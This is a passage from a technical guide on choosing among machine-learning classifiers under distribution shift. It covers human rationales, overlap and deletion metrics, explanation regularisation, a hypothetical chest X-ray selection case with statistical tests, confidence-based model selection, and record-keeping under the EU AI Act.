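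The autoencoder may also have missed a shortcut. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a shortcut could lie in that part. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous ways to check whether their features capture what the model computes. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat data but that failed to carry over to web text. They argue that claims about a model's internals should count as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour.

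Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise argues that internal evidence will convince other people only if it rests at least partly on behaviour. A developer who can't test the candidate models on the new data can still test the method of inspecting internals on a related case. They could train two classifiers that agree on all the available data, one of which relies on a known shortcut, and ask a colleague to identify that classifier from the internals alone. If the colleague can't, the developer should put little trust in their verdict on the real candidates.

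## Comparing models with human rationales

An expert who reads a model's explanations may be swayed by how sensible they look. Human rationales reduce this risk, because people mark the parts of an input that justify its label before they see any model's explanation. A program then measures how closely each candidate model's explanations match these marks.

### Collecting rationales

For text, annotators usually give rationales by highlighting words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven collections of these rationales into one format. One of them, e-SNLI, covers language inference and has strict rules about what to highlight. If the premise entails the hypothesis, annotators must highlight at least one word in the premise. If the premise and hypothesis contradict each other, they must highlight at least one word in each. If neither holds, they may highlight words only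 in the hypothesis.

A model's score depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) let annotators of product and film reviews mark only adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs. A model that correctly relies on the word "but" would lose points under that rule. Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. If a long review contains ten complaints and the annotator marks three, a model that uses the other seven scores poorly. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected comprehensive rationales, which mark all the supporting evidence, for some of their test sets.

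For images, an eye tracker can record a person's gaze, or people can mark regions directly. A third way is to show people a blurred picture with a question and let them sharpen one region at a time until they can answer. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps of the sharpened regions for 40,554 pairs of images and questions. People can also write their reasons as sentences, which can express background knowledge that no highlighted word contains.

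Annotators agree fairly well about which words to highlight. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranges from 0.62 to 0.85 in six of the ERASER collections. It is 0.74 for e-SNLI, but that figure is somewhat too high because it compares each of three annotators with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed crowd workers on 200 examples from a set of short film reviews. Workers took about 141 seconds per example to give a label, 110 to highlight a rationale for a known label, and 263 to do both. At 110 seconds each, adding rationales to 1,000 labelled examples takes about 31 hours. DeYoung and colleagues cite studies of other tasks in which rationales added little to labelling time, so a developer should time a small batch first.

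### Measuring overlap on one sentence

Suppose two models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and both label this sentence positive: "Spielberg made a warm, clever, very funny film." Nearly all the training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. Model A relies on the words of praise and model B on the director's name. The table gives each word's attribution score.

| Word | Marked by a person | Model A | Model B |
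|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| made | | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| a | | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| warm | yes | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| clever | yes | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| very | yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| funny | yes | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| film | | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The person marked four words, so we take each model's four highest-scoring words as its rationale. For model A these are "clever", "very", "funny" and "film", and for model B they are "Spielberg", "made", "funny" and "film".

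Token F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that the person marked, with recall, the share of the person's words that the model's rationale includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Model A gets three of the four words right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Model B gets only "funny" right and scores 0.25 on each.

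Intersection over union (IOU) compares unbroken spans of words. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number they cover together. Model A's span "clever, very funny film" shares three words with the marked span, and together they cover five, so the IOU is 0.6. Model B's best span, "funny film", has an IOU of 0.2. DeYoung and colleagues count a span as a match if its IOU is above 0.5, so only model A has a match. They then calculate an F1 score from the matches.

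The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the full ranking, so it requires no cutoff. The usual estimate averages the precision at the rank of each marked word. Model A's marked words are at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95. Model B's are at ranks 3, 5, 6 and 7, which gives 0.45. A random order would average 0.62 here, because half the words are marked.

### When high overlap is misleading

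All three measures assess plausibility, which is agreement with people. They reflect faithfulness only to the extent that the attribution scores are faithful to the model. Suppose the developer had used attention weights instead, and model B's weights were identical to model A's scores. Model B's F1 would rise to 0.75, but the model would still base its answer on the director's name.

Overlap can also mislead even when the attribution scores are faithful, because the shortcut may be a word that people mark. For the premise "The man is asleep" and the hypothesis "The man is not asleep", an annotator would mark "not" as evidence for "contradiction". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" matches that mark, but it gives the same answer for the hypothesis "The man is not awake", which follows from the premise.

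### Deletion tests

Deletion tests check whether the highlighted words affect the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues use two:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Here *m(x)<sub>j</sub>* is the model's probability for the class *j* that it predicted from the full input *x*, *r* is the model's rationale, and *x* \ *r* is the input without the rationale. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the probability, and low sufficiency, because its words alone give nearly the same probability as the full input.

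In the example, both models now have the same four highlighted words.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the highlighted words | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Only the highlighted words | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| **Comprehensiveness** | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **Sufficiency** | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The overlap scores are equal, but the deletion tests show that model B's answer hardly depends on the highlighted words. A developer can also delete the words that the person marked, which requires no attribution method. If a candidate model is still confident when given only "Spielberg made a film", it is relying on something other than the marked words. This test works best with comprehensive rationales, because otherwise the remaining words may also be good evidence.

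DeYoung and colleagues compared attribution methods on the same models. Attention had a higher AUPRC than LIME on five of the seven data sets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, one model had an AUPRC of 0.525 with attention and 0.073 with LIME. Comparing candidates is therefore fair only if the developer uses the same method for all of them, though that method may still suit one candidate better.

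The deletion scores also need a baseline. On e-SNLI, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, only slightly above the 0.081 for words ranked at random, so that score is very weak evidence of faithfulness. Deleting words produces odd sentences, which may be enough to make a model less confident. An edited example such as "not awake" can expose the shortcut based on "not", but deletion tests can't, because "not" really does determine the model's answer.

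### Training models to match rationales

Most research on rationales uses them for training instead of for ranking finished models. Explanation regularisation adds a second term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}},$$

where *L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual classification loss, *L*<sub>expl</sub> measures the difference between the model's attribution scores and the human rationale, and *λ* sets its weight.

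Joshi and colleagues trained language models this way on SST, the set of short film reviews, and tested them on three other kinds of review. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. In every row but the first, training penalised the average absolute difference between the scores and the rationale.

| Training | SST (ID) | Amazon products | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
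| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| All rationales, gradient scores | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| All rationales, attention scores | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Word lists, gradient scores | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| Random 5% of rationales, gradient scores | 94.4% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| Random 15% of rationales, gradient scores | 94.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
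| Random 50% of rationales, gradient scores | 93.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 89.8% |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, but out-of-distribution accuracy rose by up to 6.4 points. In language inference, training on e-SNLI rationales raised the F1 score on MultiNLI from 46.2 to as much as 55.3. The result depended on the method, however. One version that used a separate network trained to produce the attribution scores reached only 74.7% on long film reviews.

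Adding rationales to only part of the data gave erratic results, with 5% doing better than 15% or 50%. When Joshi and colleagues instead chose the 5% on which the model's top words had the lowest importance scores, accuracy on long reviews was 96.5%, slightly above the result with all rationales. They tried five ways of choosing examples with only three runs each, so that result may be partly luck. On synthetic tests of specific language skills, only the model trained with all the rationales beat the model trained on labels alone.

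In another experiment, 30 minutes spent on rationales helped about as much on average as 24 hours spent on new labels. The rationales covered only 16 of the 1,000 training examples, and new labels from different annotators initially lowered accuracy. This result is a reason to try a few rationales when time is short, but the ratio may not hold on another task.

Joshi and colleagues automatically highlighted any word found in two published lists of emotional words, so nobody had to mark individual reviews. This worked about as well as human rationales on other kinds of review. The benefit may therefore come from pushing models towards sentiment words in general, and not from exactly what annotators marked.

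### Human attention for questions about images

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, applies the same idea to images. It first divides each image into regions and gives each one a human importance score,

$$s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}},$$

where *E*<sub>in</sub> and *E*<sub>out</sub> are the average human attention inside and outside the region. A region with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.75. The network's own importance for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. Training penalises every pair of regions that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

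Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on VQA-CP, the benchmark in which answers common in training are uncommon in the test. With human maps for about 6% of the questions, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, and accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly. When they instead trained the network's attention weights to match the maps, accuracy was 39.4%, no better than the original model's. They also hid regions one at a time and found that the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. Matching attention to the maps therefore did little to constrain which regions the network used.

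Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Reversed random guessing does even better on these questions, so a gain there is weak evidence that a model makes better use of the image. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports a more direct check that replaced each human importance score with one minus that score, so that training favoured the irrelevant regions. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the result with the correct scores. HINT therefore probably improves accuracy through some general effect of the extra training, and better accuracy after training on rationales does not prove that a model relies on what people marked.

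### A model can match rationales without using them

The same doubt applies to text. Stacey and colleagues (2022) trained attention weights in the last layer of a language-inference model to match human explanations and reported better out-of-distribution results. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested whether this kind of training changes which words a model relies on, using film reviews instead of language inference and training 15 copies of each version.

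They compared attention in the last layer with other attribution methods that the training had not targeted. One of these, DecompX, follows each word's contribution through all the layers. In the table, overlap is the area under the ROC curve, where a random order of words scores 50. "Forced match" means training had to bring the explanation loss close to the lowest value they could reach. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers.

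| Training | Attention overlap | DecompX overlap | F1 on SST (ID) | F1 on long film reviews | F1 on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, ordinary training | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Attention, forced match | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Attention rollout, forced match | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

Training on attention more than doubled the overlap with human rationales as measured by attention, but left the overlap measured by DecompX almost unchanged. The network had learned to produce weights resembling human rationales in its last layer, while the lower layers worked much as before. A developer who ranked candidates by attention overlap would put these models far above those trained on labels alone, without good evidence that the two groups use different words.

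Forcing a match across all layers changed what the models relied on, since the scores from every attribution method then matched human rationales more closely. But these models did worse on both ID and OOD data. The version with moderate OOD gains had barely changed in what it relied on, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that its main benefit was fewer runs that generalised badly. The words people mark may leave out evidence that the model needs, so relying on them more isn't always an improvement.

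### Using overlap to rank finished models

The evidence for choosing among finished models by overlap is thin, and most of it is discouraging. Ferreira and colleagues tested the idea directly by plotting each model's overlap with human rationales against its accuracy on OOD reviews. They found no clear correlation, whether they measured overlap on ID or OOD text. ID accuracy did not predict OOD accuracy any better. The models they compared within each version differed only in their seeds, so the test is close to a choice developers often face. However, the study covered one task and one pretrained model.

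GLUE-X compares more varied models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 19 pretrained language models and measured which phrases of up to three words most affected each model's score for the correct label. They then calculated the F1 overlap between those phrases and human rationales. These are five of the results for sentiment:

| Model | Overlap with human rationales (F1) | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
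| ELECTRA-small | 20.5 | 89.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 20.2 | 94.7% |
| T5-large | 17.7 | 93.8% |
| GPT2 | 13.1 | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 11.5 | 93.1% |

Choosing by overlap would select ELECTRA-small, which is 5.3 points less accurate than ELECTRA-large and 3.7 points less accurate than RoBERTa-large, the model with the lowest overlap of the 19 models. Across the full set, the rank correlation between overlap and OOD accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.1 for sentiment and 0.6 for language inference. The rank correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.94 for sentiment and 0.97 for language inference.

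Overlap was therefore a much worse guide than ID validation accuracy here. But the high correlations for ID accuracy also mean that these test sets contain few cases where a common shortcut fails, which is where rationales are most likely to help. If two bird classifiers have the same ID accuracy but one relies on the bird's shape and the other on the background, a faithful attribution map should overlap far more with a person's outline of the bird for the first model than for the second. Neither GLUE-X nor Ferreira and colleagues' study included models known to rely on a shortcut outside the marked part of the input, so how well overlap works in that situation remains an open question.

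### Models that write their own reasons

Some language models give a written reason with each label, which researchers call self-rationalisation. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B to do this and tested them on 19 out-of-distribution data sets for natural language inference, fact-checking and finding invented content in summaries.

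Most of these data sets had no human reasons to compare with, so they scored the explanations with another language model trained on human judgements of whether an explanation is acceptable. The scores correlated with new human ratings at 0.48, the highest of four automatic measures. Across the many models they trained, those that gave better explanations also tended to give more accurate labels. The table shows four of the models, with F1 and acceptability averaged over the 19 data sets.

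| Model | Training explanations | F1 for labels | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, full data | Human (e-SNLI) | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 examples per class | GPT-3 (e-FEVER) | 63.2 | 30.7 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 examples per class | Human (e-SNLI) | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| T5-Large, full data | GPT-3 (e-FEVER) | 56.9 | 19.1 |

A developer who picked the model with the highest acceptability would lose 6.9 points of F1, despite the positive trend across all models. The trend is also less useful than it seems, because the scoring model was given the correct label and judged whether the explanation supported it. An explanation for a wrong answer would therefore usually score badly because the answer was wrong, and a developer who had the correct labels could measure accuracy directly. The scores also measure whether explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful to how the model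 reached its answer.

### Rationales from language models

Language models can also supply the rationales, which saves human labour. GPT-3, a 2020 model, wrote the e-FEVER explanations, and Yang, Glockner and colleagues removed some incorrect ones before using them. Even so, the e-FEVER training explanations had an average acceptability of 0.39, compared with 0.67 for the human ones in e-SNLI. Models trained on e-SNLI generally wrote better explanations, while those trained on e-FEVER generally predicted labels better on out-of-distribution data.

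The two collections also differ in subject and length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the explanations. The scoring model was trained on data related to e-SNLI, which may have favoured that collection. GPT-3 is far behind the models of 2026, so its explanations are a poor guide to the quality a developer could get now.

Even if generated rationales were better written, the annotating model could share a shortcut with a candidate. It may then mark the spurious feature as the reason for the label, and the candidate that relies on that feature will get the highest overlap with the rationales. Before using generated rationales to compare candidates, a developer can have people independently mark a sample of the same inputs and check whether the two sets of marks agree. The sample should include inputs where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

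## Making the choice when the checks disagree

A developer who runs several checks on the same candidate models will often get a different winner from each. The table lists what each check requires, what it can detect and how it typically fails.

| Check | Needs | Can find | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation accuracy | Held-out labels the developer already has | Candidates that learned the task badly | Picking a model whose shortcut still works in the validation data |
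| Label-free scores, such as ATC or agreement between models | Unlabelled target data | A likely fall in accuracy | Missing a shortcut that leaves the model confident, or one that all candidates share |
| Accuracy on target data | Labels from the target, from a dozen to several hundred | The most accurate candidate at that site | Choosing between close candidates by luck, or overlooking a rare group |
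| Accuracy on data from another site | Labels from that site | Candidates whose shortcut fails there | Picking a model whose shortcut fails only at the target |
| Editing tests | A named suspicion and a way to edit the input | Reliance on the named feature | Missing features nobody named, or reacting to traces of the edit |
| Expert inspection | Expert time and an explanation method | Shortcuts nobody had suspected | Missing signals that people can't see, or accepting an explanation because it sounds sensible |
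| Analysis of internals | Access to activations and specialist time | Differences that the available data can't show | Trusting a pattern that holds only on familiar data |
| Overlap with human rationales | Inputs marked by people, and attribution maps | Candidates that use the wrong part of the input | Rewarding plausible maps that are not faithful |

The studies behind these rows used different tasks, models and shifts, so their error rates can't be compared.

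### Four X-ray classifiers

In a hypothetical case, a developer has four classifiers, trained at one hospital, that label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, and must choose one for use at a second hospital. The developer pastes the first hospital's tag onto images that lack it and counts how many of each classifier's predictions change. A radiologist has also outlined the region that justifies each label, so the developer can measure how much each classifier's attribution maps overlap with the outlines.

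| Candidate | ID accuracy | Predictions that the tag flips | Accuracy on 400 new-hospital images | Rationale overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 40% | 71% | 0.60 |
| B | 94% | 3% | 84% | 0.30 |
| C | 93% | 5% | 86% | 0.50 |
| D | 91% | 2% | 85% | 0.50 |

Adding up each candidate's ranks on the four checks would be a mistake. C and D would total 9.5 each, and A and B 10.5 each, so A would look no worse than B. A flip rate of 40% would count as only one place worse than 5%, and A's first place for overlap would make up for it.

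The developer should drop A. The tag gives no information about the patient's lungs, but it changes four in ten of A's answers. A also gets 52 fewer images right than B at the new hospital. Even if A and B never made the same mistake, which would make the comparison as noisy as possible, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 7,000 trials. A's high overlap doesn't count against this evidence, because overlap measures plausibility. A's maps can cover the lungs in nearly all the outlined images if few of those images have a tag.

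B, C and D get 336, 344 and 340 of the 400 images right. The developer can compare two of them with McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two models gets right. If B and C differ on 40 images, C is right on 24 of them and B on 16. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. C's lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two differed on 12 images or fewer, which is unlikely for models that each make about 60 mistakes.

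Real medical classifiers are often just as hard to separate. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. In the main experiments, they trained 50 copies of each network design on each data set, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. A copy's validation accuracy poorly predicted its test accuracy. For three of the four designs, 86% to 94% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best copy by McNemar's test on 500 chest X-rays. For the fourth design, 49% were.

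The choice of statistical test affects how many models appear equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues compared 50 ConvNeXt networks on abdominal CT scans. They first checked whether the confidence intervals of two accuracies overlapped, which distinguished only two networks from the best one. With McNemar's test, only 12% of the others remained indistinguishable from the best on the test images. Part of the best network's lead is luck, since the highest of 50 scores tends to be too high. When they instead compared the others with an ordinary network from the same group, 67% were indistinguishable from it.

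### Spending the next 100 labels

The developer should label the next 100 images from the new hospital images on which B, C and D don't all agree. With two classes, one model always differs from the other two on such an image. If each pair disagrees on 10% of images, the three don't all agree on about 15%, so the developer needs to run them on about 670 unlabelled images to find 100. Each pair will disagree on about 67 of those 100.

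If C is really 2 points more accurate than B, labeling 100 images chosen this way would put C ahead about 95% of the time, compared with just under 75% for 100 random images.

Suppose C is right in 43 of its 67 disagreements with B, D is right in 42 of its 67, and C and D remain almost tied. B is now probably the weakest of the three. Its overlap of 0.30 was not enough reason to reject B, but it is a reason for the radiologist to look at B's maps. If the maps highlight the lettering at the edge of the film, for example, the developer can erase the lettering and see whether B's answers change.

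C and D remain, and more labels are unlikely to be worth their cost, because proving a 1-point difference would take almost 800 labelled disagreements. The developer can instead use a tie-break written down in advance. For example, if the first hospital will use the classifier too, the tie-break could be higher ID accuracy, which selects C.

### The final test

The developer chose C partly for its score of 86%, so that score is probably a little too high. The 100 extra labels can't correct this, because the developer picked those images for being disputed.

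The developer therefore needs a second random sample of images from the new hospital, one that wasn't used to choose the model. If C gets 420 of 500 images in this sample right, its estimated accuracy is 84%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 87%. The developer should set the minimum acceptable score before running this test. If C fails and the developer tries D on the same 500 images, those images have now been used for selection, so D needs new ones for its final test.

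Makers of medical devices in the United States receive similar advice. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* recommends that manufacturers store test data separately and uncleaned, keep them out of model development and prevent unauthorised access. The law firm King & Spalding, writing about Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, adds that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data. For the X-ray classifier, testing at a third hospital would show whether C works beyond the site whose data helped to select it.

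### Which evidence should override which

Accuracy on a random, labelled sample from the target should override every other estimate of accuracy there, as long as the gap between the models is larger than chance would explain. The sample reflects the effects of all features, including those nobody has thought of. However, it represents the target only at the time of collection, and it provides little information about groups that are rare in it.

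A failed editing test should override ID accuracy, rationale overlap and an expert's approval. A pass should count for much less, because it rules out reliance on only one feature. B, C and D all pass the tag test, but any of them could still rely on the type of scanner.

The hardest case is when these two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose A had scored 90% at the new hospital despite its flip rate of 40%. This could happen if the new hospital used no tags, or if its tags went with the same diagnoses as before. A would then be the most accurate candidate until the tagging changed. If such a change is possible and a wrong diagnosis could do serious harm, the developer should still reject A. For a low-stakes task with frequent checks, keeping the more accurate model may be reasonable.

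Expert inspection, analysis of internals and rationale overlap are best for raising suspicions, which should then be followed up by an editing test or by labeling the inputs in question. When neither is possible, these checks can break ties between candidates, but they shouldn't override a clear result on target data. ID accuracy should carry the least weight. It can rule out candidates that are plainly bad at the task, but the cutoff should be loose enough to keep a model like D.

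### An order of work

If labelled target data are available:

1. Set aside a random part for the final test before running any candidate on it.
2. Remove candidates with very low ID accuracy.
3. Compare the rest on a random part of the remaining target data, both overall and in each group large enough to measure.
4. Run editing tests for known suspicions on the candidates still in contention.
5. Spend further labels on disagreements among the leaders.
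6. Apply the tie-break, then run the final test once.

If only unlabelled target data are available, the developer should first compare how often the candidates disagree on target data and on validation data. If they disagree much more often on target data, the choice matters. If the points for pairs of models scatter widely around the agreement line, the developer shouldn't choose by ID accuracy. An expert can then look at the disputed inputs and suggest what sets them apart. The developer can test each suggestion by editing target inputs and measuring how many answers change, which requires no labels.

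Before relying on confidence scores, the developer should ask whether someone could label even a dozen of the inputs on which the models disagree. In the zoo example, a dozen labels are enough to distinguish a model that relies on shape from one that relies on background. If nobody can label them, the developer must choose based on the editing tests and an assumption about how the data will change, and should record that assumption.

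When the future shift is unknown, the developer cannot sample data from it. The developer starts instead with records of how people collected the training data, which can suggest features that may change, such as the scanner, the season or the annotator. The developer then tests how much each candidate relies on each of these features, and compares the candidates on several labelled sets that differ from the training data in different ways. Judging each candidate by its worst result is safer than averaging, because high scores on two mild shifts can hide a failure on a third. Expert inspection is most useful when the shift is unknown, since it can add to the list of features.

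After deployment, the developer can keep running the other good candidates in the background. If they start to disagree with the chosen model more often, it is time to collect labels. The developer then has a target and can follow the first procedure.

### Combining features in one model

The developer can merge the best candidates instead of picking one, by training a new model on the parts of the input that those candidates use. Teney and colleagues take the two candidates with the highest accuracy on an OOD validation set and keep every pixel that either one's mask keeps. They fill the other pixels with values from random images, then train a new model from scratch. They repeat this for as long as validation accuracy rises, usually two or three times.

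Merging differs from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of finished models. Merging lets the developer leave out the background, which an ensemble of background models would still rely on. On the four-tile collages, ordinary ensembles failed completely. Three rounds of merging raised the average of the best scores from 84.8% to 85.4%, with an upper bound of 85.5%. However, each merged model was built for one tile's test set, so no single model reached all four scores. A merged model also needs the same tests as the other candidates.

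### Choosing a model for each input

CosMoS, from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, keeps several models and uses different ones for different inputs. The reason is that a model that relies on a shortcut can be the best one wherever the shortcut works. On Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues compared standard training with JTT, the reweighting method described earlier:

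| Bird and background | Standard training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Water bird on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Land bird on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Water bird on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

CosMoS needs no target labels or group labels. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each model's confidence on held-out ID data so that all the models are about equally well calibrated.
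2. Run every model on the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Group similar inputs into clusters of about 50, based on the models' outputs.
4. For each cluster, use the model with the highest average confidence.

Confidence on a single input is noisy, and averaging over a cluster reduces the noise. The table shows average accuracy over test sets with different mixtures of groups. MetaShift is another image collection.

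| Data set | Best single model | Average of the models' outputs | CosMoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | 89.9% | 87.2% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| MultiNLI | 81.4% | 82.0% | 81.6% |

The gains on images are about one point, but they are larger when measured by regret, the average shortfall against the best model for each group. On CelebA, regret fell from 6.0 points for the best single model to 1.5. On MultiNLI, the clusters did not match the groups, and averaging the outputs worked slightly better. Averaging the models' weights helped with checkpoints from one training run but gave 50% on Waterbirds, the same as guessing.

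CosMoS can also pick a single model. Chen and colleagues ran it on six JTT networks trained on Waterbirds with different settings. For each test group, the network that CosMoS used most often had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy. The result is encouraging for developers who lack target labels, but it comes from one data set and one training method.

Like ATC, CosMoS fails when a model stays confident after its shortcut stops working. If the background model stays more confident than the shape model at the zoo, CosMoS uses the background model throughout and is right half the time. CosMoS also doesn't help if the models are all alike, and Chen and colleagues advise against using it where the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race or gender. For the X-ray classifiers, it could still select A for any cluster in which A is the most confident, so the developer should leave A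 out.

### Withholding some or all predictions

A developer can also let the software answer only when several good models agree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only if every member agreed. Their diagnoses were more often correct, and in most cases two such ensembles agreed more often than two single networks did. On chest X-rays, though, all the networks still got some images wrong in the same way. These networks differed only in their starting weights, and the tests included no deliberate shift in the data, so shared errors could be more common at a new hospital.

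In the invented case, B, C and D agree on 340 of the first 400 images. Suppose all three are wrong on 30 of those. If a radiologist reads the other 60, the software is 91% accurate on the 340 it handles, compared with 84% to 86% for each model on all 400, but the 30 shared errors go unnoticed.

Deploying none of the candidates is the right choice if none meets the minimum score, or if they disagree widely on target data and nobody can label any of it. If four models all follow the tag, even the best of them would still follow it after deployment.

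### What to record about rejected candidates

When several models are equally accurate, accuracy can't explain why the developer chose one of them. A patient whom C classifies as healthy and D classifies as ill could reasonably ask for another reason for the choice. Black and colleagues propose that developers write down a "meta-rule", a set of criteria that any acceptable model must meet, with a justification for each. In their example, a loan model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have near-equal true positive rates across demographic groups. They recommend stating how the model should behave, rather than a procedure expected to produce that behaviour.

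A rule for the X-ray classifiers could require ID accuracy within 4 points of the best, a flip rate below 10% for the tag, and at least 80% accuracy at the new hospital. Classifier A fails this rule and the others pass. The developer should write the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily find criteria that favour a preferred model.

Black and colleagues also want the record to include the limits of the search, such as money, staff and data, so that an outsider can judge whether the developer looked hard enough for a better model. For each rejected candidate, it helps to note the evidence and what would reopen the decision:

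| Candidate | Decision | Evidence | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rejected | The tag flips 40% of predictions; 71% at the new hospital | None without retraining |
| B | Passed the rule, not chosen | Right on 24 of 67 disagreements with C; low overlap unexplained | More labels that favour B |
| D | Passed the rule, not chosen | Level with C at the new hospital; lower ID accuracy | Use at a site where tags vary |

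Black and colleagues describe three ways to proceed when several models pass the checks. A majority vote among the models gives consistent answers, which suits a government agency. Drawing a model at random for each decision suits frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show. Drawing one model at random and keeping it may suit hiring or lending, where a person rejected by one firm should have a chance with another firm's model. Black and colleagues distinguish a deliberate random draw from an arbitrary choice, which a developer makes without considering the alternatives.

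The models that passed also have a use after the choice. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose giving users a conflict ratio for each case:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1},$$

where *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of models that predict each class. If seven of ten models call an X-ray abnormal and three call it normal, the ratio is 0.3. A ratio near the maximum of 0.5 is a reason for a person to decide.

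The developer should vary the training data as well as the seed to find enough conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues built a synthetic task in which half the cases had no predictable answer. Training 200 decision trees on different random samples of the data revealed most of this conflict, while training 10,000 trees on the same data missed much of it. The study counted any model within 10 points of the best as comparable, which is too loose for a choice like the one between B, C and D. A low ratio does not rule out a shortcut that all the models share.

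In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to keep some of this record. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required technical documentation, including the key design choices with their rationale, decisions about trade-offs, the validation and test data, and dated, signed test reports. The list doesn't include rejected models, but a developer could hardly explain the choice of C without mentioning them.

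The documentation must also cover accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a conflict ratio is one way to meet this requirement for individuals, though a provider might read the phrase as allowing figures for groups alone. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
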